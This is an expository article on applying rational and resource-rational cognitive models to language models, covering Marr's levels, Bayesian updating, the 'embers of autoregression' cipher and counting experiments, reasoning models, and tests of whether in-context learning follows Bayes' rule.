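# Resource-Rational Cognitive Models as Explanations of Language Model Behavior

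## Rational explanation in cognitive science and its use on language models

Rational explanation is a method in cognitive science that explains a system's behavior by what evolution, learning or training has shaped it to do and how much it can compute. The researcher specifies what the system has to achieve, what its environment is like and how much computation thinking takes, then works out the best behavior under those conditions and compares it with what the system does. Psychologists developed the method to explain human memory, judgment and choice. Since about 2023, researchers have also applied it to large language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

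Rational explanation is attractive partly for practical reasons. A language model consists of billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand, and tracing an answer back through them is slow. An explanation that starts from the problem the model has to solve can skip this tracing, at least at first, but it may not explain how the network works internally.

### Three levels of analysis

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain any machine that processes information. The computational level concerns what problem the machine solves and why it solves that problem. The algorithmic level concerns how the machine represents its input and output, and what procedure it uses to get from one to the other. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

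Marr's example was a supermarket cash register. It adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately or together comes to the same total, and a refund cancels a purchase. According to Marr, these conditions define addition, so one can work out what the register computes without opening it. They don't determine how it adds. It might use decimal numerals and carry from right to left, or it might use binary numerals and reach the same totals. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the register on entirely different hardware.

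Marr described the levels as only loosely coupled, and some phenomena need explaining at just one or two of them. The afterimage left by a light bulb is explained by the physical mechanism of the eye. A satisfactory explanation of the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations, has to mention that the drawing has two equally plausible readings in three dimensions.

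This looseness lets a researcher study the problem before the mechanism, but it also means that many procedures are compatible with a correct account of the problem. Marr thought that errors could help narrow them down, because different algorithms fail in different ways when they have too little information or reach the limits of their performance. He and his collaborator Tomaso Poggio gave up their first algorithm for stereo vision because of such evidence from experiments on human perception, but kept their computational theory unchanged.

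### From rational analysis to resource-rational analysis

The psychologist John Anderson turned the computational level into a working procedure. Anderson, in *Is human cognition adaptive?* (1991), asked whether one can predict what human cognition produces by assuming that it is an optimal response to the demands of the environment. The predictions then come from the statistics of the environment, and the researcher needs no theory of how the mind is built. He called this rational analysis, and his 1990 book *The Adaptive Character of Thought* divides it into six steps:

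1. State exactly what goals the system serves.
2. Build a formal model of the environment to which it has adapted.
3. Assume as little as possible about its computational limits.
4. Derive the optimal behavior from those assumptions.
5. Compare the predictions with the experimental literature.
6. If they miss, revise the assumptions and repeat.

Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015) point out in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* that the procedure has no rule for when to stop revising, and critics have charged that a modeler who can keep revising can fit anything. The procedure also depends on a premise, made explicit by Anderson, that the ideal solution to a problem is informative about a system only to the extent that the system solves the problem well. For people, the usual justification is that evolution and learning have tuned the mind to its surroundings. Human performance under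 natural conditions does come close to optimal in perception and motor control, but it often does not in judgment and decision-making, where experiments from the late 1960s onward found people systematically breaking the rules of logic, probability and expected utility.

In papers of 1955 and 1956, the economist Herbert Simon argued that a sensible way of deciding has to suit both the limits of the mind and the structure of the environment, an idea now known as bounded rationality. His best-known example is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, illustrate it with a person who faces seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. If every payoff of the second gamble lies between $5.50 and $9.75, the person may take it without looking at the other five. But they complain that many later writers used "bounded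 rationality" without specifying the bounds. Infinitely many mechanisms are bounded in some way, so the phrase alone predicts very little.

Resource-rational analysis is an attempt to make the bounds precise by including them in the optimization. The researcher first works out the ideal solution with no limits at all. Next comes a proposal about the basic operations available to the system, such as recalling one memory or imagining one outcome, and what each of them costs. Among all the procedures that those operations allow, the researcher then looks for the one with the best balance of accuracy and cost, and tests its predictions against behavior. In symbols, the resource-rational procedure is

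h* = argmax over h in H of { E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h] }

where H is the set of procedures that the system is able to run, u is the value of the result, and E is an average over the situations that might arise. In words: choose the procedure that maximizes expected utility minus computational cost. As the cost shrinks to zero, the formula gives back the ideal solution of ordinary rational analysis. Since its output is a procedure, Griffiths and colleagues place the method between Marr's computational and algorithmic levels.

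One objection to the formula is that finding the best way to think looks harder than solving the original problem, so a limited mind could not do it. Lieder and Griffiths reply that evolution, development and learning have already done most of the optimizing, and the person making the decision only has to apply the resulting rule. The same reply could apply to a language model, with training in place of evolution. In *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, a paper on modeling decisions in computing systems, Benthall and Lujan (2026) describe the approach as applying to both human and artificial cognition, with a penalty for using cognitive resources included in the agent's utility function.

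### A worked example

Suppose an agent must choose between options A and B, and its evidence gives A a 0.7 chance of being the better one. An ideal reasoner always picks A and is right 70% of the time. But suppose the agent cannot access the 0.7 figure directly and can only draw samples from its belief. For each sample, it imagines one way things might be, with more likely possibilities coming up more often, and notes which option is better. It draws k samples and picks the option that was better in most of them.

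*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) works out how such an agent performs. Let p be the chance that A is better and q the chance that most of the samples favor A. The agent is right if it picks A and A is better, or if it picks B and B is better, so its probability of being right is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). With one sample, q is 0.7 and this probability is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. With three samples, q rises to 0.784, the chance that at least two of them favor A. The table extends the calculation to more samples and subtracts an illustrative 0.015 per sample from a score of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one.

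| Samples | Chance of picking A | Chance of being right | After paying for samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a coin toss) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.580 | 0.565 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.614 | 0.569 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.635 | 0.560 |

Three samples are best, so an agent that thinks exactly as much as it should will pick B about 22% of the time, against its own evidence. Those choices are mistakes by the standard of an ideal reasoner, but avoiding more of them would take more thinking than it is worth.

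The prediction depends heavily on the cost per sample. At a cost of 0.02, the best number of samples drops to one, and the agent picks B 30% of the time. At 0.01, the best number rises to five. The model makes a risky prediction if the researcher can measure the cost independently. A good match is less impressive if the researcher fits the cost to the choices the model is meant to explain, because the cost is then a free parameter.

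Vul and colleagues accounted for the time each sample takes. Suppose someone has 100 seconds to make choices between two options, needs one second to act, and earns $1 for each correct choice, with no penalty for errors. Guessing at random 100 times earns $50 on average. If they take one sample before each choice and sampling also takes a second, they can make only 50 choices, so they would earn at most $50 even with perfect accuracy. If each error instead loses $1, one sample per decision is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling.

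The calculation was meant to explain a puzzle in the human data. When people are told that a cake has been in the oven for 45 minutes and estimate its total baking time, their median answer matches the best statistical prediction. But individual answers are spread out much as the possible baking times are, as if each person had thought of one or two cakes. The calculation shows that answering this way can be sensible, but it doesn't show that people do it because extra samples take time and effort. It also assumes that a sample is easy to draw, although for complicated beliefs producing even one good sample can be a hard computation.

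### Bayes' rule and the workings of a language model

The "best statistical prediction" in such studies usually comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis h after seeing data d:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

P(h) is the prior, the belief before the evidence. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The result, P(h | d), is the posterior. Suppose a coin is fair with prior probability 0.9, and otherwise bent so that it lands heads 80% of the time. After three heads in a row, the likelihoods are 0.125 for the fair coin and 0.512 for the bent one. Multiplying each by its prior and rescaling the products to add up to 1 gives posteriors of 0.69 for the fair coin and 0.31 for the bent one. The chance of heads on the next toss is the average of the two coins' probabilities of heads, weighted by these posteriors, which is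 0.69 × 0.5 + 0.31 × 0.8, or about 0.59. Statisticians call this average the posterior predictive.

Log posterior odds, the logarithm of the ratio of two hypotheses' probabilities, are often easier to work with because evidence adds. The log odds for the bent coin start at ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20. Each head adds ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47, so after three heads they are −0.79. It would take five heads to bring them above zero, where the bent coin becomes the more probable hypothesis.

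A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. In pretraining, developers run it over a very large body of text and adjust its weights, the strengths of its internal connections, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of that probability. Over the long run, a predictor gets the lowest penalty when its probabilities match how often each token follows a given stretch of text. If the text might come from any of several sources, as the tosses might come from either coin, the ideal predictor weighs the sources by how well each accounts for the words so far, and its forecast is the posterior predictive. This is the main mathematical reason to expect Bayes' rule to describe language models, but it applies to the ideal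 predictor, and a real network may fall short of that.

Fine-tuning follows pretraining and trains the model further on chosen examples or with rewards for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Both stages change the weights. During in-context learning, the model adapts to a few worked examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. In chain-of-thought, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A standard network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer chain lets the model do more computation. This extra computation can be counted in tokens, rather like the samples in the example above.

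To study how a network works internally, researchers record its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict some quantity, such as the truth of a statement, from those activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the network uses it. To test that, researchers use causal interventions, in which they change the activations, for example by copying in those from a different input, and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. Activation steering is a related technique that adds a vector to the activations to make some behavior more or less likely.

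### The case for applying the method to language models

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, make the fullest case that these methods carry over to language models. The group, which includes Thomas Griffiths, who helped develop resource-rational analysis, argues that cognitive scientists have spent some 70 years trying to understand a system from the outside, and that anyone who can study a commercial language model only through its behavior is in a similar position. Their central point is that Anderson's first step, specifying the system's goal, is easier for a network because people wrote down its training objective, while psychologists have to guess what evolution shaped a mental ability to do. Researchers can therefore start from the objective, the part of the system we understand best, and reason toward its behavior. In the "embers of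 autoregression" experiments, researchers used this approach to predict, from next-token training alone, that models would do worse when the correct answer is improbable text.

Ku and colleagues argue that an ideal Bayesian solution is a useful standard even if networks don't match it perfectly, because the departures are what need explaining at the algorithmic or implementation level. When GPT-4 (2023) estimated the probabilities of logically related events, its answers violated the rules of probability in a systematic pattern that resembled the human one. Such departures need careful interpretation because they may reflect the wording of the question rather than a missing ability.

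The argument about the objective is strong but limited. A rational analysis also needs a description of the environment, Anderson's second step, and a language model's environment is its training data. The developers of many leading systems do not release this data, so outside researchers have to estimate how common a phrase or task was from other collections of text. Fine-tuning adds other objectives, applied one after another, so next-token prediction may explain some of a deployed assistant's habits and not others. Researchers also cannot infer what a network learned to do just from what training rewarded, as they cannot infer what a person wants just from the fact that evolution rewards reproduction. They can avoid the first two problems by training a small network on data they generated from known rules, because they then know the objective and environment completely and can compute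 the ideal solution. They would still need to test whether the findings hold for a large commercial model.

### Whose costs?

The larger difficulty is that machines need not share any of the resource limits on human thought. Psychologists have a fair idea of what is scarce for a brain. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces much of what is distinctive in human thought to limits on time, computation and communication. A person has to learn everything from less than a million hours of experience, with one brain of fixed capacity, and cannot copy its contents into anybody else's. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on more than 400 billion tokens, which would take over 5,000 years to say aloud. Engineers can also copy what one machine learns to another.

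Systems with different constraints can have different good solutions to the same problem. A computer can solve any Rubik's cube in 20 moves or fewer by looking up the shortest path in a very large table. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves, but their methods, which work through intermediate goals such as finishing one side, fit into a short booklet. A researcher who assumed the computer had human constraints would wrongly predict that it used the human method. Griffiths does, however, expect machines to resemble people more closely when they face the same constraint, such as when a program has to learn a new user's habits from a few examples.

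Language models have their own limits, which Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, identifies as compute budget, the length of text a model can take in at once, and the range of its training data. Teo argues that people depart from the textbook solutions to economic games because they cannot carry out the full calculation, whereas a language model has seen those solutions in training and can retrieve them without calculating. If so, models should not show human-style deviations in well-known games, and their deviations in unfamiliar games should differ from those of people. The evidence Teo collects fits this only partly. Models do play closer to the theoretical solution than people do in number-guessing games. But in one comparison of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the textbook solution is to defect, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%. Retrieving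 the textbook answer cannot explain this result, though habits left by fine-tuning or the way people write about cooperation might.

It also matters whether a resource limit applies during training or during use. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), a paper on metacognition in language models, distinguishes using effort well within a task from acquiring knowledge efficiently across tasks. People do both throughout life, but most language models do them separately. Training takes a great deal of computation and fixes the weights, which the model then uses with some further computation for each token. A limit on what a network could learn during training may affect its answers long afterwards, even when the prompt is short and computation is plentiful. So the cost term in a rational model of a language model has to come from the network and its training, and a researcher who borrows one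 from psychology needs independent evidence that it constrains the network.

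## Predicting errors from the training objective

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) start from next-token prediction, also called autoregression, and derive the mistakes a model should make when people use it for something else. They call this the teleological approach, after the Greek word for a goal. They compare the expected mistakes to human back pain, which people get from walking on two legs with a body plan that evolved for four. A network trained to predict internet text may likewise be influenced by how common a phrase is online when it is counting or decoding, even though that frequency is irrelevant to those tasks.

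### Why a text predictor should favor probable answers

Given an input, an ideal predictor picks the output with the highest P(output | input). By Bayes' rule, this is also the output that maximizes

P(input | output) × P(output)

Here P(output) is the prior and P(input | output) is the likelihood. In a task with one right answer, the prior should have no effect, because every wrong answer has a likelihood of zero. But a network's estimates of the likelihood are rarely exact. If it estimates a likelihood above zero for some wrong answers, the prior can lead it to choose one of them.

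Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model has to count a list of 29 letters. The evidence from the list favors 29 over 30 by 5 to 1, but 30 is more common in text, so the prior favors it by 10 to 1. The combined odds are 2 to 1 for 30, so the model answers 30. If the list has 30 letters and the evidence favors 30 over 29 by 5 to 1, the prior and the evidence agree. The odds are then 50 to 1 for 30, and the model answers correctly even though it counts no better than before.

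McCoy and colleagues derived two further predictions from the same argument. A model should do worse on tasks that are rare in its training text, because with less experience, its likelihood is noisier and it relies more on the prior. Improbable inputs should also cause errors, but less often, since networks usually cope with new examples of a familiar task. The argument is at Marr's computational level, so it doesn't require the network to compute a prior and a likelihood separately.

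### The experiments on GPT-4

The 2023 experiments tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which have a simple rule that works for any input. One task was the shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, is popular in online forums for hiding spoilers. To vary the probability of the answer, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones to make a second set, and shuffled the words of that set to make a third. They measured probability with GPT-2, an older model, and task frequency with a public collection of web text, so the prior was not a free parameter fitted to GPT-4's mistakes.

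GPT-4 decoded rot-13 correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. The gap was larger in the counting results, which Ku and colleagues also cite. GPT-4 counted lists of 30 letters correctly 97% of the time and lists of 29 only 17%. The table gives some of GPT-4's other results.

| Task | Probable or common case | Improbable or rare case |
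|---|---|---|
| Reverse the words of a sentence | 97% (probable answer) | 53% (improbable answer) |
| Swap each article with the word before it | 83% (probable answer) | 2% (improbable answer) |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% (common word results) | 67% (rare word results) |
| Make an acronym | 76% (from first letters) | 3% (from second letters) |
| Sort words | 80% (alphabetical order) | 32% (reverse alphabetical order) |

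Several controls make it harder to attribute these gaps to task difficulty. Long lists are harder to count than short ones, so the researchers compared list lengths that are unusually common numbers in text with the lengths next to them. Accuracy was still much higher for the common numbers. For sorting, they used numbers as a comparison, because ascending and descending order appear about equally often in web text, while alphabetical order appears about 150 times as often as its reverse. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions, at 82% and 80%. With ciphers, it decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, the shift that Julius Caesar used, but only 2% with a shift of 2. No obvious measure of difficulty would make a shift of 2 so much harder than shifts of both 1 and 3.

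Improbable inputs had weaker effects, as predicted. The large exception was a task in which GPT-4 had to give the birthdays of public figures. It was right 99% of the time for the most frequently mentioned people and 23% for the least. A birthday can't be worked out from a name, so the model has to have learned it in training. In two of the four counting comparisons, input probability had a small effect in the direction opposite to the one predicted, which McCoy and colleagues could not explain.

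The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Output probability had a significant effect in every test except two. Gemini failed to decode any ciphers, and Claude 3 showed no clear effect on acronyms. Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well, which suggests a more general method, though its accuracy still jumped at a shift of 13.

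### Advance predictions and a simpler explanation

In the most convincing test, McCoy and colleagues predicted which wrong answers the models would give. They changed one word in an ordinary sentence to a similar but implausible word, such as "own" to "owl" in a sentence about people building a bridge of their own, and encoded the result in rot-13. If the prior caused the errors, the models should restore the ordinary word. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both did so more often than they gave the correct answer.

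Other patterns fit the theory less well or were explained only afterwards. With a shift of 10, which it could hardly decode, GPT-4 sometimes produced famous quotations, including the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, as one would expect from the theory when a model has almost no usable evidence. But GPT-4 also decoded "decision" as the rarer word "decryption", apparently because the instructions were about ciphers. The theory can account for this if the prior depends on the whole prompt, as a next-token predictor's expectations would, but researchers then have more freedom to choose a suitable prior after seeing the error. GPT-4 also did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, although 13 is by far the most common in the public web text. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data had a different mix of documents, which outsiders cannot check.

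A simpler explanation is that models do better on strings and tasks they have seen more often. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, favor a version of this. They gave GPT-4o messages with a shift of 3 and told it to output only the answer. It got 64% right when the text was English words and 10% when it was nonsense words. They conclude that the model had probably memorized the encoded forms of particular words.

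For task frequency, the two explanations are hard to separate, because lack of practice also causes the effect in the Bayesian argument. They differ more over output probability. Encoding and decoding in rot-13 are the same operation, since shifting a letter by 13 twice returns the original letter. Yet GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when decoding into ordinary English and 21% when encoding it. A bias toward probable output predicts this gap, but so does more practice at decoding, which Musawi and Lu suspect GPT-4o had.

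Chain-of-thought experiments separate the two better. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4 decode seven-letter strings one letter at a time and then write out the whole word, which only requires joining the decoded letters. With a shift of 4, GPT-4 decoded every letter correctly for 26 of 100 common words but then wrote 7 of those 26 incorrectly. For nonsense strings, it decoded every letter correctly 21 times but then wrote the wrong string in 14 of those cases. The bias toward common words also helped when GPT-4 had decoded letters incorrectly. It still gave the right answer in 34 of 74 such cases for common words, but in only 1 of 79 for nonsense strings.

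A preference for probable words can explain why a model would discard letters it has already decoded correctly, which is hard to explain by practice with the cipher. Memorization also seems to contribute, because with the much more common shift of 13, GPT-4 recovered from wrong letters in 55 of 84 cases for common words. In a regression covering all 25 shifts, both output probability and the frequency of the shift predicted accuracy.

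GPT-4 also made more errors when it had to count more places along the alphabet, in whichever direction was shorter. The training objective does not predict this effect. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the arithmetic, but each extra step through the alphabet seems to have added a chance of error. A resource-rational model would have to include this as a limit on computation.

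The experiments also cannot show that next-token prediction in particular is the cause. The 2024 journal paper acknowledges that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and that any statistical learner would probably do better on common tasks. The experiments are good evidence that GPT-4's errors reflect the statistics of text, but weaker evidence about which training objective led it to learn those statistics.

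### Adding a second objective

The original analysis left out everything after pretraining. This omission matters more for reasoning models. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to train these models to work through a long chain of thought before answering. A correct count receives the same reward whether the answer is 29 or 30. The new objective therefore favors gathering stronger evidence, but it doesn't necessarily remove the prior from pretraining.

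In the earlier example, suppose the model can count the list again and each count gives independent evidence of 5 to 1. Two counts give 25 to 1, which outweighs the prior of 10 to 1, so the model now answers 29. A list of 30 letters needs only one count. By this reasoning, reinforcement learning should raise overall accuracy and hide the effect of probability on easy problems, but the effect should persist on harder ones. Improbable answers should also take more work. However, repeated counts by the same network are unlikely to be fully independent, so some mistakes would remain no matter how many times the model recounted.

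OpenAI's o1 (2024) was an early model of this kind, and its results broadly match. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that a preview version decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them is wider, at 45 percentage points compared with 38 for GPT-4. Reinforcement learning made the model much better at the task without making it less sensitive to the probability of the answer.

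Task frequency had less effect. On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions of a task, often scoring near 100%. On a harder sorting test that used only words beginning with the letter i, it did substantially better in alphabetical than in reverse order. It also decoded text shifted by 13 letters better than text shifted by 12, but only when the answers were less probable. o1 scored 100% on acronyms made from first letters and 99.9% on those made from second letters, but it used far more tokens on the second kind. Three of the five pairs of tasks showed almost no difference in tokens.

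McCoy and colleagues regard these results as support for their approach, since a system trained on two objectives showed signs of both. The prediction was not very risky, because they had said beforehand that o1 might be less sensitive to probability because of its reasoning training, or might stay sensitive because it had probably also been trained on next-word prediction. Many mixtures of the two outcomes would have counted as a success. A stricter test would require working out in advance how much each objective contributes, which is difficult when the developer does not publish training details.

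### Reasoning models and coding agents since o1

Nobody appears to have repeated the original matched tests on the leading models of 2026, so the size of the effect in those models is unknown. The newer evidence is less direct. *CipherBank* (2025), a test of decryption, found that ordinary chat models tended to produce fluent but wrong text, while o1 and another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, kept more of the cipher's pattern but made slips in applying it. This is what one would expect if reasoning training strengthened the evidence relative to the prior. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a method for writing better instructions automatically and found that the instructions helped more on uncommon shifts than on common ones. They also helped some weaker reasoning models, including o3-mini on its low-effort setting, which suggests that some of these models still had room to improve on rare ciphers.

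Programming languages provide a harder test of task frequency. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, gave models problems they could solve in Python and asked for solutions in languages hardly anyone uses. Even in the easiest of these languages, the best score was about 11%. Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, let newer models run code and correct their work. GPT-5.4 on a high reasoning setting solved 99.7% of the problems across four rare languages. In Brainfuck, a language with a handful of symbols, it often wrote a Python program that generated the Brainfuck code. When the researchers forbade generating code this way, its score fell from 79 of 80 problems to 29.

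The model was, in effect, turning a rare task into a common one. McCoy and colleagues had expected tools to help, because a Python program follows its rule regardless of how probable the answer is. But the fall from 79 to 29 doesn't isolate the effect of task frequency. Brainfuck programs are long and a small change can break them, so the language would be hard to write even with plenty of practice. Comparing shifts of 12 and 13 is much fairer.

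A more direct approach is to measure the prior when there is no evidence. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small Gemma and Llama models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. A random string gives no evidence for one shift over another, so any consistent preference has to come from the model. They treated each answer's log odds as the sum of the prior's log odds, the evidence from the prompt, and noise. With no evidence, the estimated prior is close to the model's average log odds over many strings. All three models they tested had clear preferences, which differed between models. If the prior only reflected how often each shift appears in web text, models trained on similar text should have agreed more closely.

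## Testing whether language models update beliefs by Bayes' rule

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell measured only the models' priors, but Bayes' rule determines how far each new piece of evidence should move a forecast. In-context learning is the natural way to test this because the prompt supplies the evidence.

### In-context learning as inference over latent concepts

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, set out to explain why a model trained only to continue text can pick up a task from a few examples. If a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish". Nothing in the prompt mentions that the task is to name nationalities. Xie and colleagues attribute this ability to the way documents hang together.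 A short biography usually goes from name to nationality to occupation, so a model that predicts biographies well has to work out early on what kind of document it is reading. They call this hidden property a concept. The examples in a prompt give evidence about a concept in the same way as the opening of a document, and the forecast is

P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

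where the sum runs over all the concepts in the training text. This is the posterior predictive, with concepts in place of the two coins in the earlier example.

With each new example, the log posterior odds of the right concept over its rivals should rise. But prompts join examples in ways that ordinary text rarely does. A biography rarely goes straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each boundary between examples adds some misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, the right concept becomes more probable than its rivals if the evidence inside each example outweighs the error at its boundary. The proof assumes that the network has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly, that a simple random process generated the text, and that the concept in the prompt also occurred in training.

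They then trained small networks on artificial text with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. In-context learning failed when the training text contained only one concept or when the prompts used concepts absent from training. A 16-layer network answered 85% of prompts correctly and a 12-layer network 81%, although both predicted ordinary text from the data set equally well. The theory cannot explain this difference because it describes only the distribution of the text. It also does not explain why rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

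### Why a Bayesian forecast should not drift

Order effects matter because many prompts list examples in no meaningful order. A sequence is exchangeable if every ordering of the same observations is equally probable, as with repeated flips of one coin. A Bayesian who assumes a sequence is exchangeable must therefore make the same forecast whatever order the observations come in. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that an unlimited sequence is exchangeable exactly when it behaves like independent draws from one fixed but unknown source.

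The assumption also restricts what a forecaster can learn from imagined data. Take a coin whose bias is unknown, with a uniform prior that treats every possible bias as equally likely. After h heads in n flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Seven heads in ten flips give 8/12, or 2/3. Now let the forecaster imagine an eleventh flip, using its own forecast, and treat the result as real. With probability 2/3 the imagined flip is heads and the forecast rises to 9/13. With probability 1/3 it is tails and the forecast falls to 8/13. The average is

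(2/3 × 9/13) + (1/3 × 8/13) = 26/39 = 2/3

So the average forecast is still 2/3, and it would stay 2/3 after any number of imagined flips. This is called the martingale property. A particular sequence of imagined flips may raise or lower the forecast, but a systematic drift would mean that the forecaster was learning about the coin without looking at it.

### Drift in imagined data

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned this property into a test. Their motivating example is a drug trial that has data from 50 of its 100 patients. The company running it might ask a language model to simulate the remaining 50 and use the results to decide whether to stop early. If the model's forecasts drift as it simulates patients, the decision depends partly on evidence the model made up.

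The study compared data generated by Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of GPT-3 with data from a Bayesian predictor. The prompts stated that the observations were independent draws from the same source, so their order carried no information.

In the first experiment, the models received 50 coin flips and generated 25 or 100 more. Over 25 flips, most of them stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 the main exception. Departures were more common over 100 flips. When Llama 2 and Mistral received 100 flips and generated 1,000 more, their forecasts drifted steadily towards one side of the coin.

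The second experiment used numbers from a bell curve with an unknown mean and a known variance of 1. When the true mean was −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly drifted. GPT-3.5 failed in another way, generating numbers with a variance of only 0.71. A Bayesian who knows that the variance is 1 must forecast a variance of at least 1, since uncertainty about the mean can only increase it. In the third experiment, the models read patient records written in words and predicted whether each new patient, with or without a fever, had a disease. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 departed from the Bayesian range.

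Falck and colleagues also tested whether a model's uncertainty shrinks at the Bayesian rate when the prompt contains more real data. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while the largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to that rate. They concluded that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

The long imagined sequences are the weakest part of this evidence. Falck and colleagues point out that a model with a small chance of error at each step will probably make an error somewhere in a long sequence. At 1% per step, the chance of at least one error in 100 steps is 63%. The variance result is harder to explain away because no prior could produce it, although a number is harder to generate than a coin flip because it takes several tokens to write.

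GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models fine-tuned to follow instructions, did worst overall. Falck and colleagues suggest that this tuning made in-context learning less Bayesian, which is plausible because instruction tuning adds objectives beyond next-token prediction.

The conclusion applies to a Bayesian predictor that treats the observations as exchangeable. The ideal predictor of Xie and colleagues doesn't quite do this, because it models a prompt as one continuous document in which each example affects the next. Falck and colleagues acknowledge the difference, but note that the two kinds of predictor behave almost alike under the assumptions of the proof.

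### Forgetting and order

Coin flips also let researchers compare a model's forecast directly with the exact answer. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that several small open models gave to "heads" and "tails". All of them favored heads before seeing any flips. When the prompt stated how often the coin landed heads, models without instruction tuning largely ignored the statement and kept giving heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. As few as three sample flips noticeably improved their forecasts, but an ideal reader would have used the statement as well.

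To see how the models updated, the researchers showed them 50 flips of a coin that landed heads 75% of the time, followed by 50 flips of one that landed heads 25% of the time. Ordinary Bayesian updating did not match the models' forecasts. The fit improved greatly, and in some cases became almost perfect, when the researchers multiplied the old counts of heads and tails by a number γ before adding each new flip. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and smaller values give older flips less weight. The best-fitting values ranged from 0.31 for an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model to 0.91 for an instruction-tuned Mistral.

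Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models' errors come mainly from poor priors and that their updates are broadly Bayesian, with a slight discount on earlier flips. For some models, however, the discount is large. As the prompt gets longer, the total weight of the remembered flips levels off at 1/(1 − γ), which is about eight flips for Llama 3.1 8B and fewer than two for the Gemma model. With γ = 0.5 and a uniform prior, a model that has seen seven heads and three tails would give heads a 99% probability on the next flip if the heads came last, and 12% if the tails did. A Bayesian who treats the flips as exchangeable would forecast 67% in both cases.

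Forgetting could still be reasonable, because the coin in this experiment changed halfway through, and a Bayesian who thought that coins might change would also give recent flips more weight. But γ is a free parameter, and the fit alone cannot show whether a model has inferred that the coin might change or makes poor use of early text.

A forgetful predictor can also pass the test for drift. Suppose γ is 0.5, the remembered flips have settled at a weight of two, and the forecast is 60% heads. An imagined head raises the forecast to 80% and an imagined tail lowers it to 30%, so the expected forecast is still 60%. Passing the martingale test therefore does not show that a model is Bayesian about exchangeable data. The check on uncertainty would detect forgetting, because a predictor that remembers eight flips cannot keep growing more certain, and Llama 2's uncertainty did shrink too slowly.

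*BayesBench* (2026) showed models 100 coin flips one at a time and compared each forecast with (h + 1)/(n + 2), the Bayesian probability of heads after h heads in n flips, starting from a uniform prior. The forecasts usually moved in the right direction, but small models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently moved too far towards 0% or 100%.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the order of evidence affects a model's forecasts. They measure how much this worsens the forecasts, using the same logarithmic penalty that developers use in pretraining. They prove that a model's average excess penalty over the Bayesian predictor is the sum of the excess that would remain if the model averaged its forecasts over all orderings of the evidence and the added penalty from using a single ordering.
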